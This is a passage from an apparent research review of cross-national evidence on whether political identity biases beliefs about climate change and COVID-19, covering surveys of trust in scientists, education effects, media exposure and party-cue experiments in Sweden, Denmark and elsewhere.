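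With a larger sample, Germans do divide by ideology on at least one climate question. Stockemer and Bordeleau (2024), in *Understanding climate change conspiracy beliefs*, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of eight countries on whether climate change is a hoax and scientists are lying about it. Each step to the right on an 11-point scale raised Germans' agreement by 0.087 points on a five-point scale, give or take 0.035, after adjusting for trust in scientists, populist attitudes and other characteristics. The figure was 0.138 in the United States, 0.144 in Canada and practically zero in Lebanon. These results needn't match the Queensland ones, because the samples came from an online panel and calling scientists liars is a much stronger claim than doubting the causes of warming. But the gap is as wide in Canada as in the United States, which counts against treating the United States as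 unique. The Queensland psychologists themselves allow that the country may lie at the upper end of a range.

### Trust in scientists

More recent surveys have asked whether people trust climate scientists. Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, analysed answers from 10,641 people in 26 countries. The right trusted climate scientists less than the left did in 22 of them, according to *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, a summary from the senior researcher's institution, Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health. In China and Indonesia the left was less trusting, and in Egypt and Georgia trust did not differ between left and right.

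The difference in consistency between these results and the Queensland results is smaller than it sounds. If one counts only the direction of the left–right correlation, the right was more sceptical in 19 of the 25 Queensland samples too, and the newer study had about twice as many people per country, which made small differences easier to detect. Individual countries are still hard to predict. The Indonesian right was more sceptical than the left in the Queensland survey (0.18) but more trusting in the newer study. However, the newer study measured trust in climate scientists, while the Queensland survey measured belief in human causes. Neither had typical participants. The newer study reached mostly young people and overrepresented educated women, and the Queensland samples from poorer countries overrepresented educated people.

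Trust in scientists in general depends less on politics. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) asked 71,922 people whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other people's views. They found no credible link between trust and position on the left–right scale in 41 countries, or on the liberal–conservative scale in 48. The samples averaged about 1,000 people per country, so these null results are more informative than the Queensland ones. In several European and North American countries, right-leaning or conservative people trusted scientists less, but in parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, right-leaning people trusted them more. Comparisons between countries are rough because the trust questions did not measure quite the same thing in each one.

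*Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues, 2025) used the same survey to compare trust in the two groups. In 28 countries, being on the right reduced trust in climate scientists more than trust in scientists generally. In 16 countries the difference was reversed. A general dislike of science on the right therefore can't explain the climate gap in those 28 countries, and something specific to climate change must be involved. One weakness of the comparison is that the survey measured trust in scientists with twelve questions but trust in climate scientists with only one.

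### How an issue becomes political

The Queensland psychologists think that organised interests and party leaders attach an issue to an identity. On this view, industries with something to lose fund efforts to cast doubt on climate science, and think tanks and politicians spread that doubt. Ordinary conservatives then learn which opinion belongs to their side, rather than working out for themselves that climate science threatens their values.

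Their main evidence is a comparison with the ozone layer. In the 1970s, scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying it. The remedy was government regulation of industry, so people who dislike regulation had the same reason to doubt the science as they have with climate change. Yet the United States banned the gases in spray cans within about two years of a 1976 report by the National Academy of Sciences, while the evidence was still uncertain, and no popular movement of ozone sceptics arose. Some companies and officials tried to cast doubt on the findings, but substitutes were already on the way and the change was cheap, so industry had little reason to fund a long campaign. Fossil fuels are a much bigger business, and American think tanks promoted doubt about climate science for years. Only a minority of the 17 candidates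 for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination had endorsed the scientific consensus.

If vested interests produce the divide, it should be widest in the countries that depend most on fossil fuels. The Queensland psychologists used carbon emissions per person as a rough indication of how much a country's industries and consumers stood to lose from cutting them. In countries with higher emissions, scepticism followed ideology more closely, on every measure of ideology except belief in conspiracy theories.

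Other surveys support the emissions link only in part. In *Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs*, Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed found it again in 44 countries from the World Values Survey of 2005–2009, which asked how serious a problem climate change was. But in 22 countries from the 2016 European Social Survey, emissions made no detectable difference to the left–right gap in belief in human causes (p = 0.79). The gap in support for climate policy was actually about twice as wide in the low-emission countries as in the high-emission ones.

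A country's level of development predicted the left–right gap better. Czarnek and colleagues measured development with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. The gap was wider in more developed countries in both the European and the world survey, and the Queensland data showed a similar tendency (p = 0.09). Remsö and colleagues likewise found a stronger link between ideology and trust in countries that were English-speaking, richer or more democratic. But these characteristics tend to occur together. The United States, Canada and Australia have all of them and also emit a lot of carbon, so a comparison of a few dozen countries can't show which one matters.

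The surveys of trust fit the idea that parties shape opinion. The link between right-wing views and distrust of scientists changes direction from country to country, which would be unlikely if right-wing views alone caused the distrust. Cologna and colleagues suggest that right-wing parties have encouraged distrust in some countries and left-wing parties in others, which would explain the variation. Ghasemi and colleagues also point to political leaders and fossil-fuel campaigns in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia. They add that Americans see climate scientists as more left-wing than other scientists, which may lead people on the right to distrust them.

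European voters' beliefs about climate change are harder to explain by what their leaders say. Leaders of Europe's mainstream parties largely agree about climate change, but voters still divide between those parties partly by their views on it, according to Oxford Sparks' *European public opinion on climate change has become politicised*, which describes a study of 21 countries. Voters seem able to disagree without a campaign by their own party's leaders. In Poland, by contrast, officials have treated environmentalism as a left-wing cause, but political views made little difference to what Poles believed about the climate in 2016, as Kossowska said in Science in Poland's *Education and political views*.

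The idea that elites create the divide is still the best explanation of the American case, largely because of the ozone comparison, but it is unproven as a general rule about countries. A survey taken at a single moment can't show whether politicians lead their voters or follow them. Experiments with party cues are better suited to that question.

### Education and the educated right

Some American studies have found that educated conservatives are less likely than other conservatives to accept that humans are warming the planet, as one would expect if people use their education to defend their group's position. Czarnek and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 64 countries, using the European and world surveys together with the Queensland data.

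In nearly all the countries, more educated people were more likely to accept climate change and to take it seriously. Czarnek writes in *Education, political ideology, and climate change beliefs around the world* (Springer Nature Communities) that the link was clearest in countries with a low or middling level of development. In highly developed countries, education was still linked to acceptance on both the left and the right, but more weakly on the right. More education was very rarely linked to less acceptance, and the researchers told Science in Poland that this pattern was mainly American.

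In the world survey, the effect of education on how seriously people took climate change varied with politics and national emissions. In high-emission countries, the coefficient was 0.07 on the left and 0.01 on the right, and the second figure was indistinguishable from zero. In low-emission countries, the effect was slightly larger on the right, with a coefficient of 0.11 compared with 0.08 on the left.

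A weaker effect of education on the right is enough to produce a sophistication effect in the survey sense. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people on the left with little schooling accept human-caused warming, compared with 80% of graduates on the left. On the right, the figures are 55% and 65%. The gap grows from 5 points to 15 with education, although education has brought both sides closer to the scientists' view. The wider gap alone can't show that educated people on the right are using their skills to resist the evidence. Remsö and colleagues found that the ideological gap in trust was also wider among the more educated, though the difference was small and uncertain.

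Such surveys also leave it unclear whether education changes beliefs. People who plan ahead may both stay in school longer and worry more about the future climate. Angrist, Winseck and colleagues (2024), in *Human Capital and Climate Change*, avoided this problem by studying laws that forced people to stay in school. In 1963, for instance, Italy raised compulsory schooling from five years to eight. Italians born slightly too early to be affected could leave at 11, while those born slightly later had to stay until 14, whatever their attitude to the future. Angrist and colleagues compared people on either side of 41 such reforms in 20 European countries, allowing for the general rise in schooling over time.

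Each extra year of school increased pro-climate beliefs by 1.9 percentage points, support for climate policies by 0.8 points, and pro-climate behaviour, such as saving energy, by 3 points. The method assumes that nothing else changed for the same age groups at the same time, which is plausible over so many reforms but impossible to prove. The results average over people of all political views and apply to those who would have left school as soon as the law allowed. An extra year of school at age 12 may have quite different effects from a university degree in a committed partisan. Still, this is the best evidence that education itself, and not just the kind of person who gets it, makes Europeans more likely to accept climate change.

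### What "left" and "right" mean

The left–right scale often sorts people differently from one country to another, but comparisons of left–right gaps assume that it sorts them in much the same way. Some people think of taxes and public ownership when they place themselves on the scale, and others think of immigration, religion or the family. Gregersen and colleagues cite research showing that northern Europeans tend to be further left than southern and eastern Europeans on immigration and social questions, but further right on economic ones. A Swede and a Pole who both choose 7 out of 10 may therefore disagree on both economic and social questions.

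The labels are even less reliable in countries with a communist past. A person there who misses the state-run economy is left-wing in one sense and conservative in another. The Queensland psychologists kept their two political scales separate because answers to them are often unrelated, or even opposed, in such countries. In the European Social Survey, about 13% of people did not place themselves on the left–right scale, and the share was considerably higher in formerly communist countries.

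The choice of political scale also matters in English-speaking countries. In the table above, the gap is wider on the left–right scale in Australia and on the liberal–conservative scale in Canada. The samples are small, but party names may partly explain the difference. Australia's main centre-right party is called the Liberal Party, whereas in Canada the Liberals are the main opponents of the Conservatives, so a Canadian may read the liberal–conservative scale almost as a question about party. Even in the United States, Cologna and colleagues found that liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but found no such difference on the left–right scale.

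In the European data, which separate economic from cultural views, Czarnek and colleagues found that people with right-wing cultural views were less sure that the climate was changing. This association was more than twice as strong in the most developed countries as in the least developed (coefficients of −0.15 and −0.06). Development made no detectable difference to the association between economic views and belief in climate change. Kulin (2020) found that nationalism predicted Europeans' attitudes to climate policy better than the left–right scale did, and that nationalism was more closely tied to views on climate change in Western European countries where right-wing populist parties had recently done well. In such countries, the identity that matters to climate opinion may be a national or cultural one that the left–right scale only partly captures.

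A correlation near zero can therefore mean that a country isn't divided over climate change, or that it is divided along lines the scale doesn't measure. The Queensland psychologists corrected their results for inconsistent answers to their questionnaires, and little changed. But that correction only accounts for noise, not for people who answer consistently and mean something different by the words.

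In *The politicisation of climate change attitudes in Europe*, Fisher, Kenny and colleagues found a link in Western Europe between people's left–right position and their climate attitudes that their views on other issues did not explain. They found no such link in Central and Eastern Europe. If two people agree on taxes and immigration but differ over the climate according to which side they say they are on, identifying with that side may itself influence their climate views, as the theory of identity-protective cognition would predict.

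### From gaps to bias

These surveys show identity gaps, but none of them gave people evidence and observed how they evaluated it. Even a widening gap need not come from bias. In *Europeans' climate consciousness*, Kenny and Fisher (2025) compared European opinion in 2016–17 with opinion in 2020–22, when overall concern about the climate had risen. In the preprint, they report that the issue became more political mostly in Western Europe, and that opinion changed more on the left than on the right. A gap that widens in this way doesn't indicate that the right became more resistant to evidence.

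People who agree about the facts can still differ in how much they worry. Gregersen and colleagues found that Europeans who expected climate change to do harm were more worried than those who did not, by 0.46 points on a five-point scale at the far left but only 0.18 at the far right. They see the smaller gap on the right as a sign of motivated reasoning, but it could equally reflect a difference in values. Someone who cares less about harm to people in distant countries will worry less about it, without having misjudged any evidence.

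Lindvall and Mendy (2026), in *Shades of Swedish climate scepticism*, asked 5,280 Swedes separately about the science and about efforts to limit climate change. Fairly few doubted the science, but more doubted that the efforts were necessary or would work. A question about causes, like the one in the Queensland survey, would miss much of what Swedes disagree about. Similarly, judges of AI debates who accept the science to the same degree might still evaluate evidence about a carbon tax differently.

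The surveys and experiments together give the best reason to think that political gaps in climate belief are related to bias. Britain had a small gap in the Queensland survey and hardly any bias in Hutmacher and colleagues' experiments on emissions rules, while Australia had a much larger gap and a strong bias in Nurse and Grant's experiment. But Nurse and Grant recruited only voters from opposite extremes, which alone could have produced much of the difference in bias.

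## Beliefs about COVID-19 in the United States, Canada, Britain and Croatia

The surveys in dozens of countries couldn't show how people first came to disagree about climate change, because it had already been a political issue for decades. By contrast, hardly anyone had an opinion about COVID-19 at the start of 2020. Within months, people in every country faced the same virus but heard very different things about it from their leaders.

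Pennycook and colleagues saw the different political responses to COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada as a natural experiment. President Trump said in February that the United States was in good shape, compared the virus to flu in early March, and on 24 March proposed to reopen the country by Easter. Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister of Britain, mostly deferred to his experts. In Canada, an early analysis of tweets by members of parliament found no party playing down the pandemic, although American political disputes tend to spread to Canada. If conservatism itself makes people doubt this kind of threat, conservatives in all three countries should have doubted it. If their doubts come from politicians and the media, it should have been mainly American conservatives who doubted it.

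### A gap that grew in the United States

The researchers ran their first survey in all three countries on the day of Trump's Easter proposal. They asked people how far they believed 21 false claims about the virus, how dangerous they thought it was and what precautions they intended to take. They measured conservatism by averaging one rating for social issues and one for economic issues. In December 2020 they surveyed 697 Americans and 641 Britons, but no Canadians, using a shorter list of 12 false claims. The table gives the correlations with conservatism.

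| | United States, March | United States, December | Britain, March | Britain, December | Canada, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Perceived risk | −0.36 | −0.54 | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Precautions | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.07 | −0.02 | −0.17 |

In March, the correlation between conservatism and false beliefs was 0.17 higher in the United States than in Britain, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.28. It was only 0.05 higher than in Canada, which could easily be chance. The only sign of a difference between Americans and Canadians was in perceived risk, and it was significant only after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income, education and health. By December, the gap between the United States and Britain on false beliefs had grown to 0.30, and conservatism was also more strongly linked to perceived risk, precautions and reluctance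 to be vaccinated in the United States.

The American increase of 0.20 between March and December is too large to be chance, but the British increase of 0.07 could be, because its margin of error is about 0.11. A change of wording may also have contributed to the British increase. In March people rated themselves from "liberal" to "conservative", and in December the researchers added "left" and "right" to the labels, which probably made the question clearer to Britons.

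In March, 69% of Britons believed at least one of the false claims, compared with 66% of Americans and 61% of Canadians. The countries differed in how closely these beliefs followed people's politics.

Canadian politicians largely agreed about the pandemic, but the Canadian public was divided almost as much as the American public, which doesn't fit the idea that national leaders create the divide. Canadian conservatives may have been listening to American politicians and broadcasters. The survey can't confirm this, because the researchers asked Canadians only about Canadian news outlets. Three countries are also too few to isolate the influence of leaders. An experiment on support for pandemic policies in seven countries provides better evidence about that influence.

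### Better reasoners had fewer false beliefs

Pennycook and colleagues also tested for a sophistication effect. They gave everyone a science quiz, a numeracy test and a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place (second, not first). They also asked people to rate the profundity of sentences made of random buzzwords, such as "The invisible is beyond new timelessness", and gave lower scores to those who found them profound. They averaged the four results into one score.

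People with higher test scores had fewer false beliefs in every country. In March the correlation was −0.34 in Canada, −0.40 in Britain and −0.46 in the United States. None of these three countries showed any sign of a sophistication effect. The American estimate for the interaction between conservatism and test scores was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.08. Even the top of that range is small next to the coefficient of 0.24 for conservatism itself, so this null result is more informative than most of those from the experiments with numerical tables.

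In December there was some sign of a sophistication effect among Americans, but it depended on the measure of politics. For false beliefs, the interaction between ideology and test scores was practically zero (−0.01). The interaction was 0.11 (margin of error 0.04 to 0.18) with a 14-question scale of attachment to the Democratic or Republican Party, which included questions about solidarity with the party. The party scale is arguably the fairer test, since the theory is about belonging to a group.

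The correlation between test scores and false beliefs was −0.43 among strong Democrats and −0.21 among strong Republicans. Better reasoners on both sides had fewer false beliefs, but the difference was smaller among Republicans, so the gap between the parties widened with ability, much as the climate gap widened with education in high-emission countries.

Among strong Democrats, higher scores also went with seeing more danger in the virus (a correlation of 0.32), while among strong Republicans the correlation was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Pennycook and colleagues focused on Americans in this part of the December analysis, so it isn't evidence that the British were different.

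### What people had heard

Americans' trust in particular news outlets predicted their false beliefs about COVID-19 better than their politics did. Pennycook and colleagues grouped the outlets by whether conservatives or liberals trusted them more, with Fox News and Breitbart in the conservative group and CNN, the New York Times and several others in the liberal one. When they added trust in each group of outlets to their model of the March data, conservatism no longer predicted false beliefs (0.07, p = 0.143), while trust in conservative outlets did (0.34). In the December data, conservatism still predicted false beliefs after the same adjustment (0.18, p < 0.001), but only about half as strongly as trust in conservative outlets (0.38).

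The December interaction between party and test scores also lost its significance when the researchers controlled for trust in the media. The estimate fell only from 0.11 to 0.08, and the new margin of error barely includes zero, so the loss of significance means less than it might seem to. The same model produced a more informative result: high scores went with a larger reduction in false beliefs among people who trusted conservative outlets, not a smaller one.

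Trust in the Daily Mail, The Times, The Daily Telegraph and The Sun had no detectable link with false beliefs in either month, although British newspapers also take sides. Britons who trusted these papers also tended to trust The Guardian and Channel 4 (a correlation of 0.48 in March), whereas Americans who trusted one side's outlets tended, if anything, to trust the other side's less (−0.16).

All this suggests that people may have disagreed because they heard different news, not because they were protecting an identity. Suppose two Americans both believe whatever their usual news channel tells them. One hears that the virus is no worse than flu, and the other hears about overflowing hospitals. They will form very different beliefs, and one of them will be badly wrong, though they reason in the same way. American channels did differ like this. *The safest time to fly*, a study of how Fox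 News affected behaviour, describes the channel's commentators playing down the danger and suggesting untested treatments in the first days of the pandemic.

*Information, partisanship, and preferences in a pandemic* sets out how the two explanations lead to different predictions. If people are wrong because their sources differ, giving everyone the same good information should reduce the errors. If their beliefs are tied to an identity, the information may have no effect, or people may interpret it to suit their side. It matters which explanation is right for AI debates about COVID-19 claims, because all the judges of a debate read the same arguments.

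A survey taken at one moment can't settle the question. Trusting Fox News may lead people to false beliefs, but people who already doubt the danger may also come to trust the channel that agrees with them. Or Republicans may trust Fox because trusting it is part of being a Republican. In that case, identity shapes belief partly through trust in Fox, and a model that adjusts for that trust will understate the importance of identity. Conservatism and trust in conservative outlets were also closely correlated among Americans (0.55 in March), so their effects are hard to separate. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and call for research on which factor is the cause.

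In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, the political scientists Broockman and Kalla (2025) tested how news affects beliefs by changing what people watched. In late 2020 they recruited about 800 regular Fox News viewers, 92% of whom called themselves Republicans, and offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). They quizzed these viewers regularly to check that they were watching CNN. The switch lasted 30 days, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

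AlterNet's *Fox News viewers experienced 'changes in attitudes' after watching CNN* (2022) reports that the switch had large effects on viewers' factual beliefs about current events and also changed their opinions about COVID-19 considerably. Fox had been giving its audience reasons to think the disease was not a serious threat, while CNN carried much more about the disease itself. Identity-protective cognition would predict that these committed partisans would dismiss unwelcome news from a channel they normally avoided, but many evidently did not.

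But these Fox viewers watched CNN because Broockman and Kalla paid them to. They had chosen Fox on their own, perhaps partly out of loyalty to their side. Identity might therefore affect beliefs mainly through people's choice of channel, before they have any evidence to evaluate. The experiment by Maguire and colleagues, in which Americans read tables about masks and vaccines without a partisan slant, is consistent with this.

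News coverage also appears to have changed what people did. *Cable news and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* estimates that in May and June 2021, each extra hour per week that the average household watched Fox News reduced full vaccinations by 0.35 to 0.76 per 100 people per week. The statistical method is meant to separate the channel's effect from the characteristics of the places where it is popular. The other major networks had no detectable effect.

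### Precautions in 17 countries

Maglić, Pavlović and Franc (2021), three researchers in Zagreb, looked for the sophistication effect in many more countries, though not in Croatia. *Analytic Thinking and Political Orientation in the Corona Crisis* uses data that national teams collected in 67 countries and regions in April and May 2020. The researchers kept only the countries where people's answers varied enough to analyse, which left 12,490 people in 17 countries, including the United States, Canada, Germany, Poland, Japan and Nigeria. The outcomes were physical distancing, hygiene and support for restrictions such as closing schools, not beliefs about the virus, so the results aren't directly comparable with the correlations for false beliefs in the table above.

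Politics made little difference to any of the outcomes. The strongest correlation, −0.20, was between right-wing views and support for restrictions in the United States. The right was also less supportive in Australia and New Zealand (both −0.14) and in Canada and Belgium (both −0.12), but more supportive in Poland (0.11) and Singapore (0.12). Only the American figure was clearly beyond −0.10 after allowing for the margin of error.

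Maglić and colleagues measured analytic thinking using a three-question version of the puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and a questionnaire on open-mindedness that asked, for example, whether listening to people who disagree is a waste of time. Open-minded people kept their distance more, washed more and supported restrictions more, with coefficients of 0.43, 0.32 and 0.28. People who did well on the puzzles were slightly less careful, especially about hygiene (about −0.15). Neither relationship depended much on politics. The interactions were statistically significant because the sample was large, but they were all −0.02 or −0.03, which is too small to matter.

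These results support the view that open-minded people take sensible precautions whatever their politics, and they count against a general sophistication effect. But they are a weak test of that effect. Many participants were under lockdown and could be fined for breaking the rules, which limited how much their politics could affect their behaviour. Most of the countries also had hardly any political divide for reasoning ability to widen.

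In an unplanned analysis, Maglić and colleagues then looked at the United States and Canada separately. In both countries, right-leaning people who did well on the puzzles were less inclined to keep their distance than other right-leaning people, while puzzle scores made little difference among left-leaning people. Identity-protective cognition predicts this pattern, but the interactions were small (−0.07 in the United States and −0.10 in Canada), and neither met the strict threshold of p < 0.001 that the researchers had set. The two countries didn't differ detectably.

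### Croatians without a political side

*Who Believes in COVID-19 Conspiracy Theories in Croatia?* (Tonković, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 1,060 adults, conducted in August and September 2020 with quotas for age, gender, education, region and size of settlement. Participants rated ten claims about the pandemic. About 59% agreed that the true number of infections was being hidden, 45% that scientists had made the virus in a laboratory, and 10% that it spread faster near 5G networks.

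Among Croatians who placed themselves on a left–right scale, those on the right believed the theories slightly more. The correlation was 0.14, the same as the British figure for false beliefs in March, though the two lists of claims were different. But 46% of the sample said they had no political identification, and 28% of this group agreed with the theories overall, compared with 19% of those who did identify politically. Loyalty to a political side can't easily explain the beliefs of people who say they have no side, though they may have other loyalties that the survey missed.

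Trust in science and scientists had a correlation of −0.60 with belief in the theories, by far the strongest in the survey. Part of this correlation is built in, because several of the theories accuse scientists of wrongdoing. The next strongest, at 0.32, was with a feeling of political powerlessness, which Tonković and colleagues measured with statements such as that it is wishful thinking to believe one can influence society.

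## Party cues in two-party and multiparty countries

Researchers can vary which politician's name appears on a proposal to test whether politicians shape their supporters' opinions. These party cues also work in multiparty countries, and in Sweden and Italy they had larger effects than average. Why party cues shift opinions is less clear, since people may follow a party they trust simply to save time.

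Most of these experiments measure support for policies. Supporting a policy can't be marked right or wrong the way an interpretation of a table of numbers can, so the results are less direct evidence about biased evaluation.

### One pandemic experiment in seven countries

*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 12,955 people, conducted in August 2020 through online panels in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Each person read one of two plans. The first put public health first, with strict rules and an 18-month lockdown, and the second put economic recovery first, with fewer restrictions and a six-month lockdown. The researchers attributed the plan to left-leaning politicians, right-leaning politicians, a coalition of the two, or experts, including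 the World Health Organization. People rated their support from −3 to 3.

On a seven-point scale, people on the left rated plans from left-leaning politicians 1.05 on average, and the same plans from right-leaning politicians 0.66. People on the right rated plans from their own side 0.93 and plans from the other side 0.66. Flores and colleagues measure the cue effect by adding the two sides' preferences together, which gave 0.63 in their statistical model (margin of error 0.46 to 0.80). Each side therefore favoured its own politicians by about 0.3 points. People in the centre showed no clear preference.

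The table shows the cue effect in each country and how much more warmly people felt towards their own side's politicians than towards the other side's. "Near average" means the country did not differ significantly from the average.

| | People | Cue effect | Difference in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1,589 | 1.13 | 2.99 |
| Italy | 1,586 | 1.05 | Near average |
| United States | 3,318 | Near average | 2.84 |
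| Brazil | 1,500 | Near average | 1.22 |
| Israel | 1,958 | Near average | Near average |
| South Korea | 1,484 | Near average | 2.05 |
| Britain | 1,520 | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 2.22 |

The effect was 1.09 points larger in Sweden than in Britain, a gap that exceeds its margin of error of about 0.6. The test statistics imply margins of about 0.4 points for the Swedish effect and 0.45 for the British one. If having two main parties made cues more powerful, Britain should have had the larger effect. Britons disliked the other side's politicians about as much as people elsewhere did, and Flores and colleagues do not explain why the names made no difference in Britain.

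The researchers conclude that the United States is not exceptional. Its cue effect was not significantly larger than the average (p = 0.099), but with a p-value that low, it could still be moderately larger. A follow-up experiment gives more reason for caution. Around the November 2020 presidential election, 2,463 of the same Americans read plans for sharing vaccines with other countries, some attributed to Joe Biden and the Democrats or to Donald Trump and the Republicans. Democrats rated Democratic plans at 1.13 and Republican plans at −0.15, while Republicans rated Republican plans at 1.36 and Democratic plans at −0.05. The cue effect was 2.60, about four times the seven-country average in August.

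The follow-up took place only in the United States, so Swedes might have reacted just as strongly. But if the effect can vary this much within one country in three months, an experiment on one topic in one month can't reliably rank countries. It does show that people outside the United States also respond to party cues.

Daniel Västfjäll, one of the researchers, went further in an interview with Linköping University (2022), saying that what matters is who suggests a measure, not the measure itself. The results don't support this. Replacing the health plan with the economic plan lowered support by 0.71 points, more than twice the 0.32-point difference between a plan from one's own side and the same plan from the other side.

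Support averaged 0.66 for plans from the other side's politicians, compared with 0.93 for plans from a coalition, 0.99 for those from experts and 1.00 for those from people's own side. People's own politicians therefore won about as much support as experts, which suggests that people were mainly rejecting their opponents. But the experiment had no plan without a named proposer, so it is unclear whether the other side's name lowered support or the other three raised it.

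### Two sides in a country with eight parties

To define a person's "own side" in countries with many parties, Flores and colleagues asked people which of the main political groups in their country they identified with, and counted those who only leaned towards a side as belonging to it. In Brazil the two sides were the conservative government and the progressive opposition. In Sweden they were the Social Democrats, led by the prime minister, Stefan Löfven, and the Moderates, led by Ulf Kristersson, whom many saw as the most likely alternative prime minister. Sweden's Public Health Agency represented the experts, according to Linköping University.

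The experiment thus reduced Swedish politics to two sides. A supporter of the Greens, who were then governing with the Social Democrats, would presumably have counted as left-wing and seen a plan from Löfven as coming from their own side. The large Swedish effect shows that Swedes respond to the leaders of the two main camps, but not how they respond to a party ideologically close to their own.

People in multiparty countries often care about which parties govern together. Gschwend and Meffert (2024) review research from several such countries, including Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden, and report that coalition preferences help predict people's votes even after accounting for party preferences. Someone who wants their party to govern with another has a reason to trust both, so an endorsement from the partner party may influence them almost as much as one from their own.

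If voters respond more favorably to a coalition partner's proposals than to an opponent's, researchers who sort every party into "own" and "other" will underestimate the cue effect. Suppose a voter's support for a policy is 1.0 when their own party proposes it, 0.8 when a coalition partner does and 0.4 when an opponent does. The difference between own party and opponent is 0.6. If the researchers average the partner and the opponent together as "other parties", they get 0.6 for that group, and the difference shrinks to 0.4. This makes the multiparty country look less partisan even though the voter's loyalties are the same.

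Coalitions also make party cues harder to interpret. A governing party may support a policy because it believes in it, or because it conceded the policy to a coalition partner in return for something else. Voters have less reason to suspect such a trade in a two-party system where one party governs alone.

The closest evidence in the seven-country experiment comes from plans proposed by a coalition of left and right. People supported these plans about as much as plans from their own side alone, so the involvement of opponents did not cancel the appeal of their own politicians. But an alliance of rivals in an emergency is unlike an ordinary coalition of parties with similar politics, and people may have taken it as a sign that the plan was uncontroversial.

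### Party news in Denmark

Denmark is the most studied multiparty case. In autumn 2006, Slothuus and de Vreese gave Danes short news articles on two subjects (*Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Issue Framing Effects*, 2010). The parties disagreed about whether private companies should provide more home care for elderly people, and largely agreed on a trade deal with China.

Every article on home care contained the same background facts, including that private services cost 15% less on average and that many municipalities had had bad experiences with them. In one version, a party spokesman argued that private companies would free up money for better care. In the other, he argued that they had not always done a good enough job. The spokesman belonged to either the Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, or the Liberals, who despite their name are the main centre-right party.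 The articles on China had the same structure, with the spokesman either praising the growth in exports or warning about product piracy.

The table shows how much more people supported the proposal after a favourable article than after an unfavourable one. The figures come from adding up the coefficients in one of the researchers' models. The units are roughly standard deviations of opinion.

| | Spokesman from own party | Spokesman from the other party |
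|---|---|---|
| Home care, Social Democratic voters | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Home care, Liberal voters | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| China trade, Social Democratic voters | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| China trade, Liberal voters | 1.23 | 0.63 |

Both groups followed their own party more than the other on both subjects. Slothuus and de Vreese conclude that this bias is stronger on issues at the centre of party conflict. Liberal voters ignored the Social Democratic spokesman on home care, whereas both parties persuaded both groups on trade. But the preference for one's own party was about the same on the two subjects. Adding the two groups' preferences together, as Flores and colleagues do, gives 1.00 for home care and 1.12 for trade, each with a margin of error of about 0.9. The clearer difference is that people were more willing to listen to either party about trade. With 379 people in one analysis and 356 in the other,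 the experiment could not have detected a moderate difference in bias between the subjects.

The researchers also report more bias among politically aware people, meaning those who could answer questions about which parties govern, which parties two politicians belonged to and where one party stood on immigration. On home care, the advantage of one's own party was 0.25 among the less aware and 1.70 among the more aware. This resembles a sophistication effect, but the difference was not significant in that model (p = 0.11), and on trade the two groups hardly differed. Political awareness also isn't the same as skill at weighing evidence, and a party label can't influence people who don't know what the party stands for, however biased they are.

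This kind of knowledge matters especially for coalitions. Only 48% of the participants could name the parties in the Danish government, compared with 64% in a telephone survey earlier that year. Many Danes would therefore not have recognised a coalition partner's endorsement as coming from an ally. The experiment didn't test this, because its two parties led opposing camps. About 330 people said they would very probably vote someday for one of the two, and only five said so of both. To measure a coalition partner's influence, researchers would have to add a third spokesman, for instance from the Conservatives, who were governing with the Liberals.

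Danes also follow their parties outside experiments. PoliSciData's *Danish Voters Flip Policy Views Instantly as Party Stances Change* summarises a study that surveyed the same people five times, before and after two reversals of party policy on welfare. Their opinions changed immediately and substantially, sometimes contradicting their earlier views.

Everyday party cues may be weaker than these results suggest. Rasmus Skytte took 70 real news articles about political proposals, made a copy of each without the party cues, and showed 12,177 Americans either the original or the copy. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. Real articles contain plenty of other information, so readers can easily overlook a single mention of a party.

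### Shortcut or loyalty

People can follow their party for reasons other than protecting an identity. A Danish nurse might vote for the Social Democrats because she shares their views on welfare. She hears that they oppose a change to home care, has no time to read the report, and decides that she is probably against it too. If the party has usually agreed with her, its position is evidence about whether she would like the policy.

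Leeper and Slothuus (2014), in *Political Parties, Motivated Reasoning, and Public Opinion Formation*, distinguish four ways a party can influence its supporters, depending on what the supporters want and how hard they think.

| | Wants an accurate opinion | Wants to side with the party |
|---|---|---|
| Little effort | Takes the position of a like-minded party | Takes the party's position because the group holds it |
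| More effort | Uses the party label to work out what the policy would do | Looks for reasons why the party is right |

Identity-protective cognition belongs in the right-hand column, but all four mechanisms would make people support a plan more when their own party's name is on it. The main experiments by Flores and colleagues and by Slothuus and de Vreese therefore can't show whether people use the party's name as a shortcut or follow it out of loyalty.

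Flores and colleagues asked people how they felt about the politicians before showing them the plan. After the researchers adjusted for these feelings, the advantage of one's own side reversed slightly (from 0.32 to −0.17). This does not clearly favour loyalty as the explanation, because the measure averages liking, warmth and trust, and someone looking for a reliable shortcut would also go by trust. People also felt more positive about experts (1.15) than about their own politicians (0.65), though hardly anyone's identity depends on agreeing with the World Health Organization.

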